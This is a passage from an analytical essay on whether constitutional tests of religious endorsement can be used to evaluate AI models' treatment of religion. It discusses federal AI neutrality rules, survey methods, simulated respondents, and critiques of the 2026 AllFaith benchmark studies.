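The obvious objection to applying these tests to a commercial model is that the Establishment Clause restrains only governments. A private company may favour a religion, as a Catholic publisher does. A company also has speech rights of its own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media platform can be engaged in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Courts have not settled whether a model's replies are the company's speech. At an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to rule that they are. A dissatisfied user can also stop using a model more easily than a resident of Pawtucket can move away from a city that displays a crèche.

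The objection that the Establishment Clause does not bind a private company is correct as a matter of law. The Court once treated a company as a government, in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), after a firm that owned an entire town stopped a Jehovah's Witness from handing out religious literature. It has since read that decision narrowly. In 2019 it held that the First Amendment did not bind a private organisation running New York's public-access television channels. An AI company would not be bound by the Establishment Clause just because it had a very large number of users.

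Speech rights protect a company from the state, but they don't protect its products from criticism in an evaluation. It is harder to explain why anyone should judge a company by a standard designed for governments.

One reason is market concentration, since leaving a model helps only if the alternatives are different. A few models serve most users, and companies train them on much of the same public text, so a person who leaves one model because it assumes users celebrate Christmas may well find the same assumption in the next. This argument is stronger for ordinary users than for businesses, which can write their own system prompts or adapt a downloadable model. It also depends on whether competing models share the same defaults, which researchers can check by sending them identical prompts.

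A better reason to borrow a legal test is that, where a company claims neutrality, the test checks the company against its own description of its product. OpenAI, for example, has said publicly that its models should take an objective point of view by default. A company that sold an openly Catholic assistant would have made no such promise, and nobody could fault the assistant for recommending a priest.

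The analogy is closest to the law when a public body uses a model. Religion Clause reports that in May 2026 seven employees of the US Department of Agriculture and a federal employees' union sued over religious messages, including one for Easter, that the Secretary had sent to all staff. If a model had drafted the Easter message, the department would still have sent it, so the Establishment Clause would still apply.

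Such uses are becoming common. Hickok (2026) reports in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that federal agencies outside the military and intelligence services had listed 2,133 uses of AI at the start of 2025. More than three million military and civilian staff have access to the Defense Department's platform for AI models.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government already applies a neutrality rule to the models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, though it states that government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private marketplace. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's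 output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the requirement to disclose such judgments by revealing its system prompt, specifications or test results.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December memo from the head of the White House budget office, sets out how agencies should apply the order. It requires suitable terms in every new contract for a language model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. They must obtain basic documents about each model and may ask for more, including results of bias tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract. National security systems are exempt, and the memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

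The order's ban on encoded judgments, like OpenAI's promise about system messages, applies only to what a developer intends, so it would not cover a Christmas default that came from the training text. It also might not cover a deliberate instruction to assume Christian holidays, if the vendor published the instruction or if a holiday doesn't count as an ideological judgment. Neither document lists religion among the biases it is meant to prevent. The truthfulness requirement applies regardless of intent, so it could cover an answer that confidently states the wrong country's law.

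The order also named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the dogma it wanted to keep out, and cited an image model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. Vought's memo repeats the neutrality principle without that example, which makes it the better rule. The complaint about inaccurate images is fair, but a neutrality rule that singles out one set of ideas gives vendors a reason to look for bias in only one direction. A law that singled out a named religion in this way would conflict with *Larson*.

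Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for stronger oversight of AI, has more practical objections. The memo lets vendors test their own models, and users' complaints can go to the vendor instead of the government. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the large developers already had contracts when the memo came out. The self-testing seems the most serious weakness, because a vendor can choose prompt pairs on which its model does well. But the memo doesn't stop an agency from writing its own pairs, including pairs about religion. A personnel office could ask a model to draft a reply to an employee who wants Good Friday off, then make the same request for an employee who wants Eid off, and compare the drafts.

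## A 2001 proposal to measure endorsement by survey, and simulated observers

In 2001 Diamond and Koppelman proposed that courts use surveys to find out what message a crèche conveys to the people who walk past it. Companies already commission this kind of survey in disputes over brand names. Diamond and Koppelman explained how to design one for a religious display, down to the wording of the questions, but didn't run one themselves.

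Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in 1987 that it would be "appalling" to treat endorsement cases like trademark disputes, with witnesses testifying that they would have minded less if the crèche had stood five feet closer to the jumbo candy cane. Justice Kennedy quoted him with approval. Diamond and Koppelman reply that trademark courts now rely much more on surveys and much less on a few witnesses, whom a lawyer can pick to suit the case.

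### The Beefeater sign

The company that owned the Beefeater Gin trademark sued a Chicago restaurant called The Sign of the Beefeater. The court had to decide whether people who saw the sign were likely to think the gin company owned or sponsored the restaurant. The evidence included a survey of heads of household within five miles, half of them men and half women. The gin company won. Diamond and Koppelman argue that a crèche outside city hall raises a similar question, because people who see it may infer that the city supports a particular faith.

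Trademark judges turned to surveys partly because they distrusted their own reactions. In a 1948 case about whether "Miss Seventeen" girdles would confuse readers of the magazine *Seventeen*, Judge Jerome Frank pointed out that no one on the court was or resembled a teenage girl. He questioned some girls and their relatives himself, but admitted that this method was unsatisfactory too. Psychologists call the error he feared the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others share one's attitudes.

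### Whom to ask

Whom to survey depends on the purpose of the Establishment Clause. If it is meant to protect individual conscience, interviewers should ask members of religious minorities whether the display makes them feel like outsiders. If it is meant to keep the peace between religious groups, minorities are still the most important people to survey, and interviewers might also ask how offended they are.

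But many defenders of the clause have also argued that government support degrades religion. On that view, the people at risk are mainly those who share the faith on display. Diamond and Koppelman think a baby Jesus among candy canes and reindeer is unlikely to weaken a Jewish viewer's faith but might do some harm to a Christian's.

Since courts usually cite these reasons together, Diamond and Koppelman would survey both adherents and non-adherents and find a violation if a substantial part of *either* group perceived an endorsement. This rule is the most valuable part of the proposal because it stops a majority who see no endorsement from outvoting a small minority who do. It also lets Christians' answers count against a Christian display. If many Christians think the city is promoting Christianity, that is evidence of endorsement even if they approve.

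Visitors count as well as residents, since a display might put someone off moving to the town.

### The interview

Interviewers need a representative sample, so they shouldn't just stop people next to the crèche during a protest. Respondents should see the display itself or a realistic video of it, because the surroundings affect its meaning.

The interview starts with open questions. Respondents say what the main idea of the display is, and then who they think is sponsoring it. Those who name the government say what they think the government's purpose is. Everyone then says how the display makes them feel, and why. An answer that the city wants to show how important Christianity is to the community suggests a violation, while an answer that it wants to brighten up the square suggests none.

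Open questions come first because a list of possible answers can suggest reactions people didn't have. Someone who had noticed only the lights might agree that the city was promoting a religion once an interviewer suggested it. But people rarely put every reaction into words, so more specific multiple-choice questions follow.

Interviewers also ask these specific questions about *control displays*, whose meaning courts already agree on. One might be a "Welcome to Los Angeles" sign, which endorses no religion. Suppose 20% of respondents say that the sign promotes religion and 32% say that the crèche does. The 20% presumably reflects guessing or the wording of the question, so only the other 12 percentage points count against the crèche. Another control should be a clear endorsement, such as a large cross fixed permanently to the roof of city hall. If few respondents saw that as an endorsement,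 the questions would be flawed.

At the end, respondents give their own religion and say how much they know about any dispute over the display. Diamond and Koppelman would give more weight to people who haven't heard of the dispute, since they have less reason to answer strategically. O'Connor's observer, by contrast, is well informed, although knowing about a lawsuit is different from knowing how a public square has been used.

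Someone still has to interpret the answers. In a trademark case between Coca-Cola and Tropicana, Coca-Cola argued that 43% of the open-ended answers showed that an advertisement had misled people, while the judge put the figure at no more than 15%. Similarly, if a respondent to a survey about a crèche says the city put it up because the holidays are "a time to bring everyone together", two careful readers could disagree about whether that describes an endorsement.

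### Ten percent of whom?

Trademark courts have no fixed threshold. One court thought it too few that 7.6% of respondents believed "Yogowhip" came from the makers of Miracle Whip, but an earlier ruling in the Beefeater litigation had accepted about 10%. Diamond and Koppelman suggest 10% for religious displays too, though they call the figure arbitrary and say it could be higher or lower.

They also warn that a religious minority's share of the population might be smaller than any threshold. Suppose 50 people in a sample of 1,000 belong to minority faiths, and 40 of them see an endorsement while nobody else does. Those 40 people are 4% of the sample but 80% of the minority. The rule about either group therefore works only if the surveyors calculate a separate percentage for each.

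Reporting a separate percentage for each group requires a larger sample. If 5 people out of 50 see an endorsement, the true share in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to about 21%. Surveyors would have to interview extra members of small faiths, and should choose the groups before seeing any answers. If they split 500 people into ten groups of 50, and the true share in every group is only 5%, there is still about a two-in-three chance that at least one group reaches 10% by luck.

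With those precautions, a survey could settle some questions that judges have had to guess at. Courts withdrew trademark protection from "thermos" and "aspirin" after the public came to use them as ordinary words, and Diamond and Koppelman compare this to religious names that have lost their religious meaning. Justice Brennan suggested that "under God" had lost its religious meaning through repetition. A survey could test his suggestion, both overall and among atheists alone.

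The survey results might have embarrassed O'Connor, because Diamond and Koppelman would not have been surprised if an overwhelming majority of both Christians and non-Christians saw an endorsement in a city's crèche. Michael Schmitt's Christmas tree experiments cover part of their question about feelings, but they didn't examine what message people think a government is sending.

### Should anyone poll the meaning of a constitution?

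Raskin (2001), in *Polling Establishment*, replied that the comparison with trademarks fails because the legal questions differ. Trademark law aims to prevent confusion among consumers, so evidence that consumers are confused bears directly on the legal question. In a case about a crèche, he argued, the legal question is whether the government has actually endorsed religion, and people can be wrong about that. He argued that a judge should look at the history and the setting and ask for the most plausible reason officials included the religious elements. Neither a majority's impression nor a minority's can settle this, and Raskin thought polling would probably mislead the court.

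Diamond and Koppelman answer that under their proposal the judge would still decide the case, weighing the survey as evidence, and that an obvious case wouldn't need a survey. Interviewers would ask what a display communicates, not whether it is unconstitutional. Somebody could easily think both that a crèche promotes Christianity and that the Constitution ought to allow it.

Their better argument is that how people understand a crèche is evidence of its meaning, even for a judge who cares only about objective meaning. A crucifix is objectively a religious symbol, they write, but only because nearly everyone in the culture takes it for one. In their example about language, if a speaker says "dodo" and an ordinary listener thinks of the bird, the listener's reaction is evidence of what the word means.

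This seems right, but it doesn't answer Raskin's strongest point. No survey can establish which groups should count or how many people are enough, because those are judgments about what the Constitution protects. He also suggested that a poll taken under racial segregation might not have shown that segregation marked Black Americans as inferior. Diamond and Koppelman found that laughable, but a single percentage for the whole population could well have hidden the insult in some places. Separate results for Black respondents would have been much harder to dismiss.

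Asking neutral questions about a display's main idea is also only a partial answer to Steven Smith's objection that whether people see an endorsement depends on their views on church and state.

### Simulated people in place of real ones

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) cites an estimate that each survey costs the US federal government about $65,000. Arbel tested a cheaper method, which social scientists call "silicon sampling", in which language models simulate the respondents.

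A model asked directly what a reasonable person would think may repeat a legal textbook or give the answer the researcher seems to want. Arbel therefore ran experiments in which every answer came from a new session with no memory of the others. He randomly assigned the sessions to different versions of a story and compared the average answers. In many sessions the model also answered as a particular person, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner and mainline Protestant who leans Democrat.

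Arbel repeated three published studies of ordinary people's judgments in this way, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions from up to eight models.

In one study, on negligence, the human respondents cared much more about whether most people took a precaution than about whether it was worth its cost, which is what legal textbooks emphasise. The models' answers showed the same pattern.

Another was about consent. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip, and a shop assistant lies about either the points or what the item is. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he had consented more when the lie was about the points. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern.

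The remaining study described a $2.99 fee hidden in the small print after a company had promised no fees. People thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure the customer had consented to it, and rated it lowest for fairness. All eight models' ratings followed the same order. Five models gave answers closer to those of ordinary people than of respondents from elite law schools, but that could easily be chance.

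The models were much less accurate about the size of an effect. The table compares the human results with those of models that were assigned people to play.

| Difference measured | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra negligence if 90% of others take the precaution, rather than 10% (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Extra negligence if the precaution was worth its cost (21-point scale) | 1.11 | 4.41 |
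| Extra importance of the lie about points (7-point scale) | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| Extra consent after the lie about points (7-point scale) | 1.04 | 0.35 |

The models also rated the customer's consent lower than people did after the lie about the points, with an average of 2.42 out of 7 compared with 4.72.

Arbel concludes that models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters. He recommends them as a check on a judge's intuition, like a dictionary, or as a cheap first test of a product label before a regulator pays for a survey. He doesn't want them to decide cases. The endorsement test was a constitutional standard meant to override majority preferences, and he considers models least suitable for standards of that kind.

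These results rule out using simulated respondents to apply Diamond and Koppelman's threshold, because it depends on the share of a group that perceives an endorsement, and the models get levels like this wrong. Simulated respondents might correctly predict that moving a crèche away from the reindeer makes it look more like an endorsement, but they are too unreliable to show whether 6% or 16% of Hindus would perceive one.

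Answers also vary too little from model to model. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions about reasonable quantities to 26 models and compared the answers with a survey of 500 people. The typical answers were often fairly close, but the models' answers usually varied much less than people's. For example, nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat. This uniformity could hide a minority reaction in a simulated survey. If 12% of real readers saw an endorsement but every simulated reader gave the most common answer, the simulated result would be 0%.

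Some of the median answers also differed widely. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. Across all the questions, Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of respondents who were white, male, over 45 or university-educated. These groups all have relatively high social standing, but the researchers call for more work to confirm the differences.

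### What people put into a reasonable person

Human respondents bring assumptions of their own. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg gave American participants 11 stories in which somebody caused harm. One was about Nadia, a red-haired software engineer who shot her abusive husband while he was attacking her. In the first experiment, participants rated how normal, controllable and relevant each fact about the person was. In the second, different participants said which of those facts would also be true of a reasonable person in the same situation.

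They kept 59% of the facts and said only 6% would have to be different. Nearly all the differences were in what the person had done, such as Nadia's failure to seek help after an earlier hospital visit. Normality was the best predictor of what they kept. The odds of keeping a fact rose almost fourfold with each extra point on the seven-point normality scale.

The stories were about negligence, self-defence and provocation, so applying the result to religious displays takes some guesswork. But if people base the reasonable person on what seems normal to them, someone who grew up with Christmas trees will probably imagine an observer who did too, without noticing the choice. That would help explain how O'Connor could treat the tree as plainly secular.

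Wu and colleagues also asked whether the law should use a more specific standard, such as "a reasonable woman". Participants rated an ordinary "reasonable person" standard at 68 out of 100 on average, and standards based on demographic traits at 55. Ratings of the demographic standards were sharply split, with many near the top or the bottom of the scale. Public opinion is therefore unlikely to settle the old argument about whether courts should use a "reasonable nonadherent". Diamond and Koppelman propose reporting each group's answers separately, which makes it unnecessary to choose one standard.

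### A stand-in that shares the default

Using a model to judge another model's default framing raises a problem that Arbel's studies didn't face. Suppose a researcher shows a model the library newsletter that mentions only Christmas and asks whether any readers might feel left out. If the model that wrote the newsletter had learned to treat Christmas as the ordinary winter holiday, a second model trained on similar text may treat it that way too. Another company's model may well share the habit, since so much of the training text is the same.

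Trying to fix this by telling the model to answer as a Hindu or a Jewish reader can produce the opposite error. The instruction signals that the exercise is about religion, so the model may invent an offence that few real Hindus would feel. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that simulated samples vary too little and either flatten groups or caricature them. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) warns that using such samples in place of people may reinforce stereotypes.

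Letting the model invent its own panel of readers would be even worse. The models in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* made most people Christian or unaffiliated. They also linked other faiths to race, associating Jews with white people, Muslims with Black names and Buddhists with Asians. A researcher should instead base the panel's make-up on a census or a large survey.

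Even with the right panel, the simulation may be more accurate for some faiths than others. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work that found a skew towards Western, English-speaking and urban populations. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that in Singapore, Tan and colleagues got the most accurate results for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Christians are a minority there, so the model was not simply better at imitating the majority. A likely explanation is that its training data contained far more text by and about Christians, though the comparison can't prove this.

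Religion also seems to be a difficult subject for these simulations. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) tested how well three models could predict individuals' survey answers. When the researchers reduced the answers to two options, the models were right 63% to 73% of the time on questions about gender and politics, but only 52% to 59% of the time on questions about religion, not much better than chance. Those models are well behind current ones, which may do better.

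Evidence about particular religious minorities is thin. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) breaks down its results by faith, but it included only 27 Buddhists, 14 Hindus and 16 Muslims, and used two small models. Describing the respondent to the model sometimes improved the match with real answers and sometimes made it worse. The result was clearer in a study in Bangladesh, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), where real people's answers scored higher than simulated ones in every category of person tested.

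Real surveys can expose some of these errors before a researcher relies on a simulation. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, evaluates models against the Pew Research Center's surveys of religion in 12 Asian countries and territories. A researcher could first check whether simulated Indian Hindus answer Pew's questions as real ones did, and drop the simulation if they don't. Passing would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a model that correctly predicts how often Hindus pray may still be wrong about how a Christmas newsletter makes them feel.

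Asking a model to describe a group, rather than play a member of it, may also help. Research summarised in *Latent-Predisposition Personas* found that models describe the spread of opinion within a group better than they reproduce it through role-play. A researcher could ask a model what different Hindu readers might notice in the newsletter, and use the answers to decide what to ask real Hindus.

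Simulated readers are safest to use in pilot testing. Diamond and Koppelman wanted every questionnaire piloted to check that respondents understood the questions as intended. A few hundred simulated interviews could reveal, for instance, that "Who is sponsoring this display?" makes people look for a company's logo. The researcher could then reword the question before paying anyone to answer it.

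## Two 2026 studies of religion in model answers

A researcher can examine a model's replies directly, without simulating a reader. A consortium of four American universities published two studies of this kind in May 2026. In one, the researchers asked models for everyday moral advice and recorded whether the replies mentioned religion. In the other, they asked about converting from one faith to another and about converting the opposite way, then compared the replies.

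The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) calls its tests the AllFaith Benchmark. Deseret News (2026) lists its members as Brigham Young University (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). The Simmons Research Endowment and the B. H. Roberts Foundation supported both studies, and the foundation's executive director, Josh Coates, is a co-author of both. DZ Kalman, who interviewed the lead researcher David Wingate in a podcast on Sinai and Synapses, says the idea came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. These ties are a reason to look closely at how the researchers chose and scored their questions, though they don't make the results wrong.

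### Religion in everyday advice

Wingate and colleagues asked 27 models 150 questions that do not mention religion, such as how to practise forgiveness, how to save a marriage after infidelity and whether friends may lie to each other. Each model answered each question once, with an empty system prompt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview served as the *judge model*, rating how much religion each answer contained from 0 (none) to 4 (mainly religious).

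For the main results, the researchers counted any mention of religion as 1. The average was 0.084, so religion appeared in about 8 of every 100 replies. Naming a religion, a practice such as prayer, or a leader such as a rabbi was enough to count. Slides from CEFE-AI (2026) include a long reply about happiness that got top marks because it referred to Buddhism. A reply to someone having an affair with a co-worker got the lowest mark. It covered company policy, office gossip and the pain to families, but not religion.

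The researchers also surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each rated ten questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). In every category, people expected religion more often than the models mentioned it. Religious respondents gave the highest ratings, but non-religious respondents gave middling ones, so the gap isn't due to believers alone.

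### How the choice of questions widens the gap

The researchers began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people's expectations and models' replies differed most, so the 150 are not a representative sample of everyday moral questions. If the models had mentioned religion in 40% of replies to 100 of the discarded questions and in 5% of replies to the other 93, their average over all 343 would have been about 17%, twice the published figure. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) does not mention this selection and reports that nearly all models "failed to provide any religious content".

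An earlier round of selection leaned the same way. Of the 150 questions, 109 came from WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT. A model screened about 1.2 million possible questions and was told to keep one only if religion "likely SHOULD be part of the answer". The other 41 came from religious contributors, including 26 from Latter-day Saint materials. The researchers therefore assumed from the start that religion belonged in the answers, and the survey was their only independent check on this.

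The survey is a weaker check than it seems. The researchers told respondents that the questions might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", and didn't mention chatbots. Someone may expect a friend to mention God but not want software to do it. The instructions also described the questions as "ethical, moral or religious" and gave "moral laws" as an example of a religious idea, so some respondents may have had in mind ordinary moral advice that a judge model would score as secular. Ratings averaged about 3, or "maybe", and Wingate and colleagues don't explain whether they counted "maybe" as an expectation when they reduced the ratings to yes or no.

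Each question also got only 32 or 33 ratings. If 65% of 32 people expect religion in an answer, the true share could plausibly be from about 48% to 79%. Keeping the questions with the biggest gaps favours those that got high ratings by luck.

The 65% figure is the real result for "How old is the universe?", which the researchers present as a representative miss. GPT-5.4 said the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and listed the evidence. The answer got no credit, and the researchers comment that it left out creation narratives and creationist views. Kalman suggested to Wingate that people who expect religion in this answer may want something quite different from people who ask how to make up for past mistakes. Adding a sentence that religious traditions have their own accounts would be far milder than Louisiana's law on teaching "creation science", but a user who asks for a number and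 gets the right one hasn't obviously been denied anything.

The researchers' other featured example looks like a scoring mistake. A user who regrets a year of errors gets practical advice that ends with a suggestion to talk to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". A spiritual advisor would normally count as a religious leader, yet the researchers say the reply doesn't mention religion. They don't report comparing this judge's scores with human scores, and they leave testing its reliability to future work.

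Such mistakes would have to be extremely common to raise the 8% figure close to half. Models clearly seldom bring up religion when answering these questions, but it is much less certain how far they fall short of what people want.

### Grief

Wingate and colleagues contradict themselves about which questions models are most likely to answer without mentioning religion. In their summary and discussion, they write that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death and truth than for practical troubles such as grief. But in their results section, they report higher scores for grief than for meaning, purpose and ethics.

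The figures the consortium gave the press match those in the results section. The first three rows below come from Axios and the last from Deseret News.

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |
| Existential or metaphysical questions | 53% | 3% |

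Axios gives the models a range of 5% to 16% across all topics, which puts grief at the top of the range. The 3% for existential questions falls outside it, so the two outlets probably used different groupings. Neither set of figures supports the summary.

The discussion uses category names, such as "Death, Fate & the Human Condition", that aren't among the nine themes of the final benchmark, so it may describe the original pool of 343 questions. Discarding the questions on which models and people agreed could have removed many of the existential questions that models answered with some religious content. This is only a guess.

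The figures suggest that models left religion out of most advice on grief, as they did with nearly everything else. They don't show that models handle grief especially well, because only ten of the 150 questions are about grief. If every model mentioned religion in reply to just one of those ten, that question alone would account for 10 of the 16 percentage points.

### Is silence about religion neutral?

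Wingate told Kalman that he considers secular rationalism a principled stance but not a neutral one. The replies support his view more through what they include than through what they leave out. A reply about grief that recommends friends, family and books but not religion, which many mourners turn to first for comfort, in effect ranks religion below them.

Wingate and colleagues connect this to "symbolic annihilation", an idea named by the media researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross in the 1970s. On their account, appearing in the media is a sign that a group exists socially, and a group that never appears is gradually erased. Heather Miller Rubens, who directs the interfaith organisation ICJS, also interprets the study as evidence of a secular bias. She thinks most people who ask a chatbot what happens after death would expect some religious answers.

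There is also a good case for leaving religion out until the user names a faith, which Kalman takes to be Silicon Valley's usual approach. A user who wants a religious answer can ask for one, but a user who doesn't want one has no way to decline before the model first mentions religion. This approach also treats all faiths alike, and the model doesn't have to guess the user's faith and risk telling a Hindu to talk to their pastor. The worry about proselytising is also most serious for the people most likely to ask such questions. Someone who left a strict religious home and now asks how to get over depression may take a suggestion to pray as pressure to go back.

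Under O'Connor's endorsement test, applied by analogy, a model would fail if its answers expressed disapproval of religion. But a city doesn't endorse atheism by not displaying a crèche, and the Canadian judges in the Saguenay case regarded a state without official prayer as neutral. By this reasoning, answers that don't mention religion don't send believers the message that they are outsiders.

The comparison with an empty lawn doesn't fit when a user asks for help, because the model has to recommend something. A closer parallel is a public hospital's leaflet for bereaved families that lists counsellors, helplines and support groups but not the hospital's own chaplain. An observer who knew about the chaplain would wonder why he wasn't listed. Omitting religion from a list of comparable sources of help is therefore much better evidence of partiality than not mentioning religion when no such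 list is given.

The AllFaith scoring gives the same zero to a reply that recommends a friend, a teacher and a therapist as it does to a reply that gives the age of the universe. A more informative measure would count how many of the replies that suggest people to talk to include clergy. Wingate and colleagues noticed a pattern of this kind in informal trials but didn't report a count.

They don't ask for religion in every answer. Wingate would like replies to end, where relevant, with a sentence saying that there are religious perspectives on the question and offering to explore them. This seems a fair compromise because it leaves the choice to the user, as long as the offer doesn't appear in every reply about a bad week at work. He also argues that AI can make people lonelier and that a congregation offers human company. That is a good reason to mention a congregation, but also a reason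 to mention a choir or a bereavement group. CEFE-AI goes further, suggesting in its slides that AI could "amplify the good in religion". A model with that aim would no longer be neutral between religion and non-religion.

### Whose expectations count

All the survey's respondents were American. About 22% were Catholic, and 18% described their religion as "nothing in particular". Their answers are some evidence about what users in the United States expect, but little evidence about users in Prague or Jakarta. The researchers also translated the WildChat questions into English, so the results don't show how the models would have answered questions asked in Arabic. No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation contributed questions.

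OpenAI's figures suggest a different population. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly; most are about Islam* (2026) reports that nearly half of these requests concern Islam and just over a third concern Christianity. Users' beliefs aren't clear from their requests, and people who ask about Islam may not want religion in advice about their marriages. But if the relevant majority is that of people who ask ChatGPT about religion, it may not be Christian.

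The benchmark gives full credit for mentioning any religion, so neutrality between religions needs a separate test. A model that referred every user to a pastor would get a perfect score, although it would favour one faith in every reply.

### Asking about a change of faith

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, by Brett Israelsen and five colleagues, provides reversed prompt pairs. In each prompt, a simulated user says that he has belonged to one religion his entire life, now feels drawn to another, and would like the model's thoughts. The researchers used 14 identities: Catholic, evangelical Protestant, mainline Protestant, Sunni, Shiite, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, Jewish, Bahá'í, Latter-day Saint, Jehovah's Witness, atheist and agnostic. Matching each identity with each of the other 13 gives 182 ordered pairs, and 20 models answered all of them. A prompt about leaving Hinduism for Catholicism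 and one about leaving Catholicism for Hinduism form a reversed prompt pair.

A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, rated each of the 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. For each identity, J is a model's average rating when the user wants to join it, and L is the average when the user wants to leave. The model's asymmetry is the average size of the difference between J and L, ignoring whether it is positive or negative:

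Asymmetry = (|J₁ − L₁| + |J₂ − L₂| + … + |Jᵣ − Lᵣ|) ÷ r, where r is the number of identities.

In an invented example with three identities, a model's replies score 6 for a change from Hindu to Catholic and 4 for the reverse, 5 for a change from atheist to Catholic and 3 for the reverse, and 4 for a change between Hindu and atheist in either direction.

| Identity | J (joining) | L (leaving) | J − L |
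|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | (6 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5.5 | (4 + 3) ÷ 2 = 3.5 | +2 |
| Hindu | (4 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4 | (6 + 4) ÷ 2 = 5 | −1 |
| Atheist | (3 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5 | (5 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4.5 | −1 |

The asymmetry is (2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 1.33. The signed differences in the last column always add up to zero, because every reply about joining one faith is also a reply about leaving another. A model therefore can't favour one identity on this measure without disfavouring at least one other, and a faith may get a negative score merely because the model's replies favour other faiths more.

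A score of zero doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose a model gives a 6 to changes from Catholic to Hindu, from Hindu to atheist and from atheist to Catholic, and a 2 to each of the reverse changes. Every pair is lopsided, but J and L are both 4 for all three identities, so the asymmetry is zero. Anyone using the measure should also check the individual pairs.

Even a fair model would score slightly above zero for asymmetry, because the formula ignores the sign of differences between replies, so small chance differences never cancel out. The finding that all 20 models had some asymmetry is therefore weak evidence of bias. The repeated patterns are stronger evidence. Israelsen and colleagues got similar relative positions when they reworded the request for a smaller set of models and faiths, and all 20 models leaned the same way for two identities.

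The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed fairly well with human raters. Six people scored 28 replies, four from each point on the judge's scale. The researchers measured agreement with intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.96 among the humans and 0.90 between GPT-5.4 and their consensus. GPT-5.4 was within one point of the humans 88% of the time.

These numbers probably overstate the judge's agreement with the human raters. The sample deliberately included many extreme replies, which are easier to agree on than the thousands of more ordinary ones. The raters also belonged to the research group and knew they were looking for bias. The judge, GPT-5.4, was one of the 20 models tested, so it scored its own replies. It disagreed with the humans by 0.8 points on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often suggested combining two faiths, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the judge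 or the humans found those replies more encouraging. A disagreement of that size could change how models appear to treat a faith such as Buddhism, for which they suggest combining practices more often than for a stricter religion.

### Which faiths the models favoured

The religions involved accounted for 30.2% of the variation in ratings, and the choice of model for 14.8%. Another 21.1% came from particular combinations of religion and model, meaning that models differed in which faiths they encouraged.

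On average across the models, Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh identities were the most favoured, and Jehovah's Witness, atheist and agnostic identities were the least. Every model favoured Catholics and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that a model would encourage a user to leave the faith were 58% higher for a Jehovah's Witness than for a Catholic, and the odds that it would encourage joining were 67% lower. But for nine of the 14 identities, too few models agreed for the researchers to report a common direction.

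The models were less hostile to atheists and agnostics than the ranking suggests. On average, they encouraged users both to join and to leave these groups, but they encouraged leaving more. With Jehovah's Witnesses, they encouraged leaving and discouraged joining.

A bias towards majority worldviews doesn't explain this ranking. Sikhs and Bahá'ís are small minorities both in the United States and worldwide, while Evangelical Protestants, one of the largest American groups, are not among the top three. Atheism's low position also counts against the idea that models leave religion out of everyday advice because their developers want to promote unbelief. Kalman assumed in the interview that atheism had done well, and Wingate corrected him. Wingate guesses that the models learned from the many negative comments online about atheists and Jehovah's Witnesses. Companies worked to remove antisemitism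 and hostility to Muslims after researchers exposed both in early models, but he suspects that nobody checked for hostility to Jehovah's Witnesses.

An average over 20 models can also differ from what a particular user will see. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured Buddhism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it. America Magazine reports that Grok leaned towards atheists and against Muslims, whereas OpenAI's models did the reverse. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of faith, and the others tended to encourage it. The researchers accept either attitude if a model applies it evenly.

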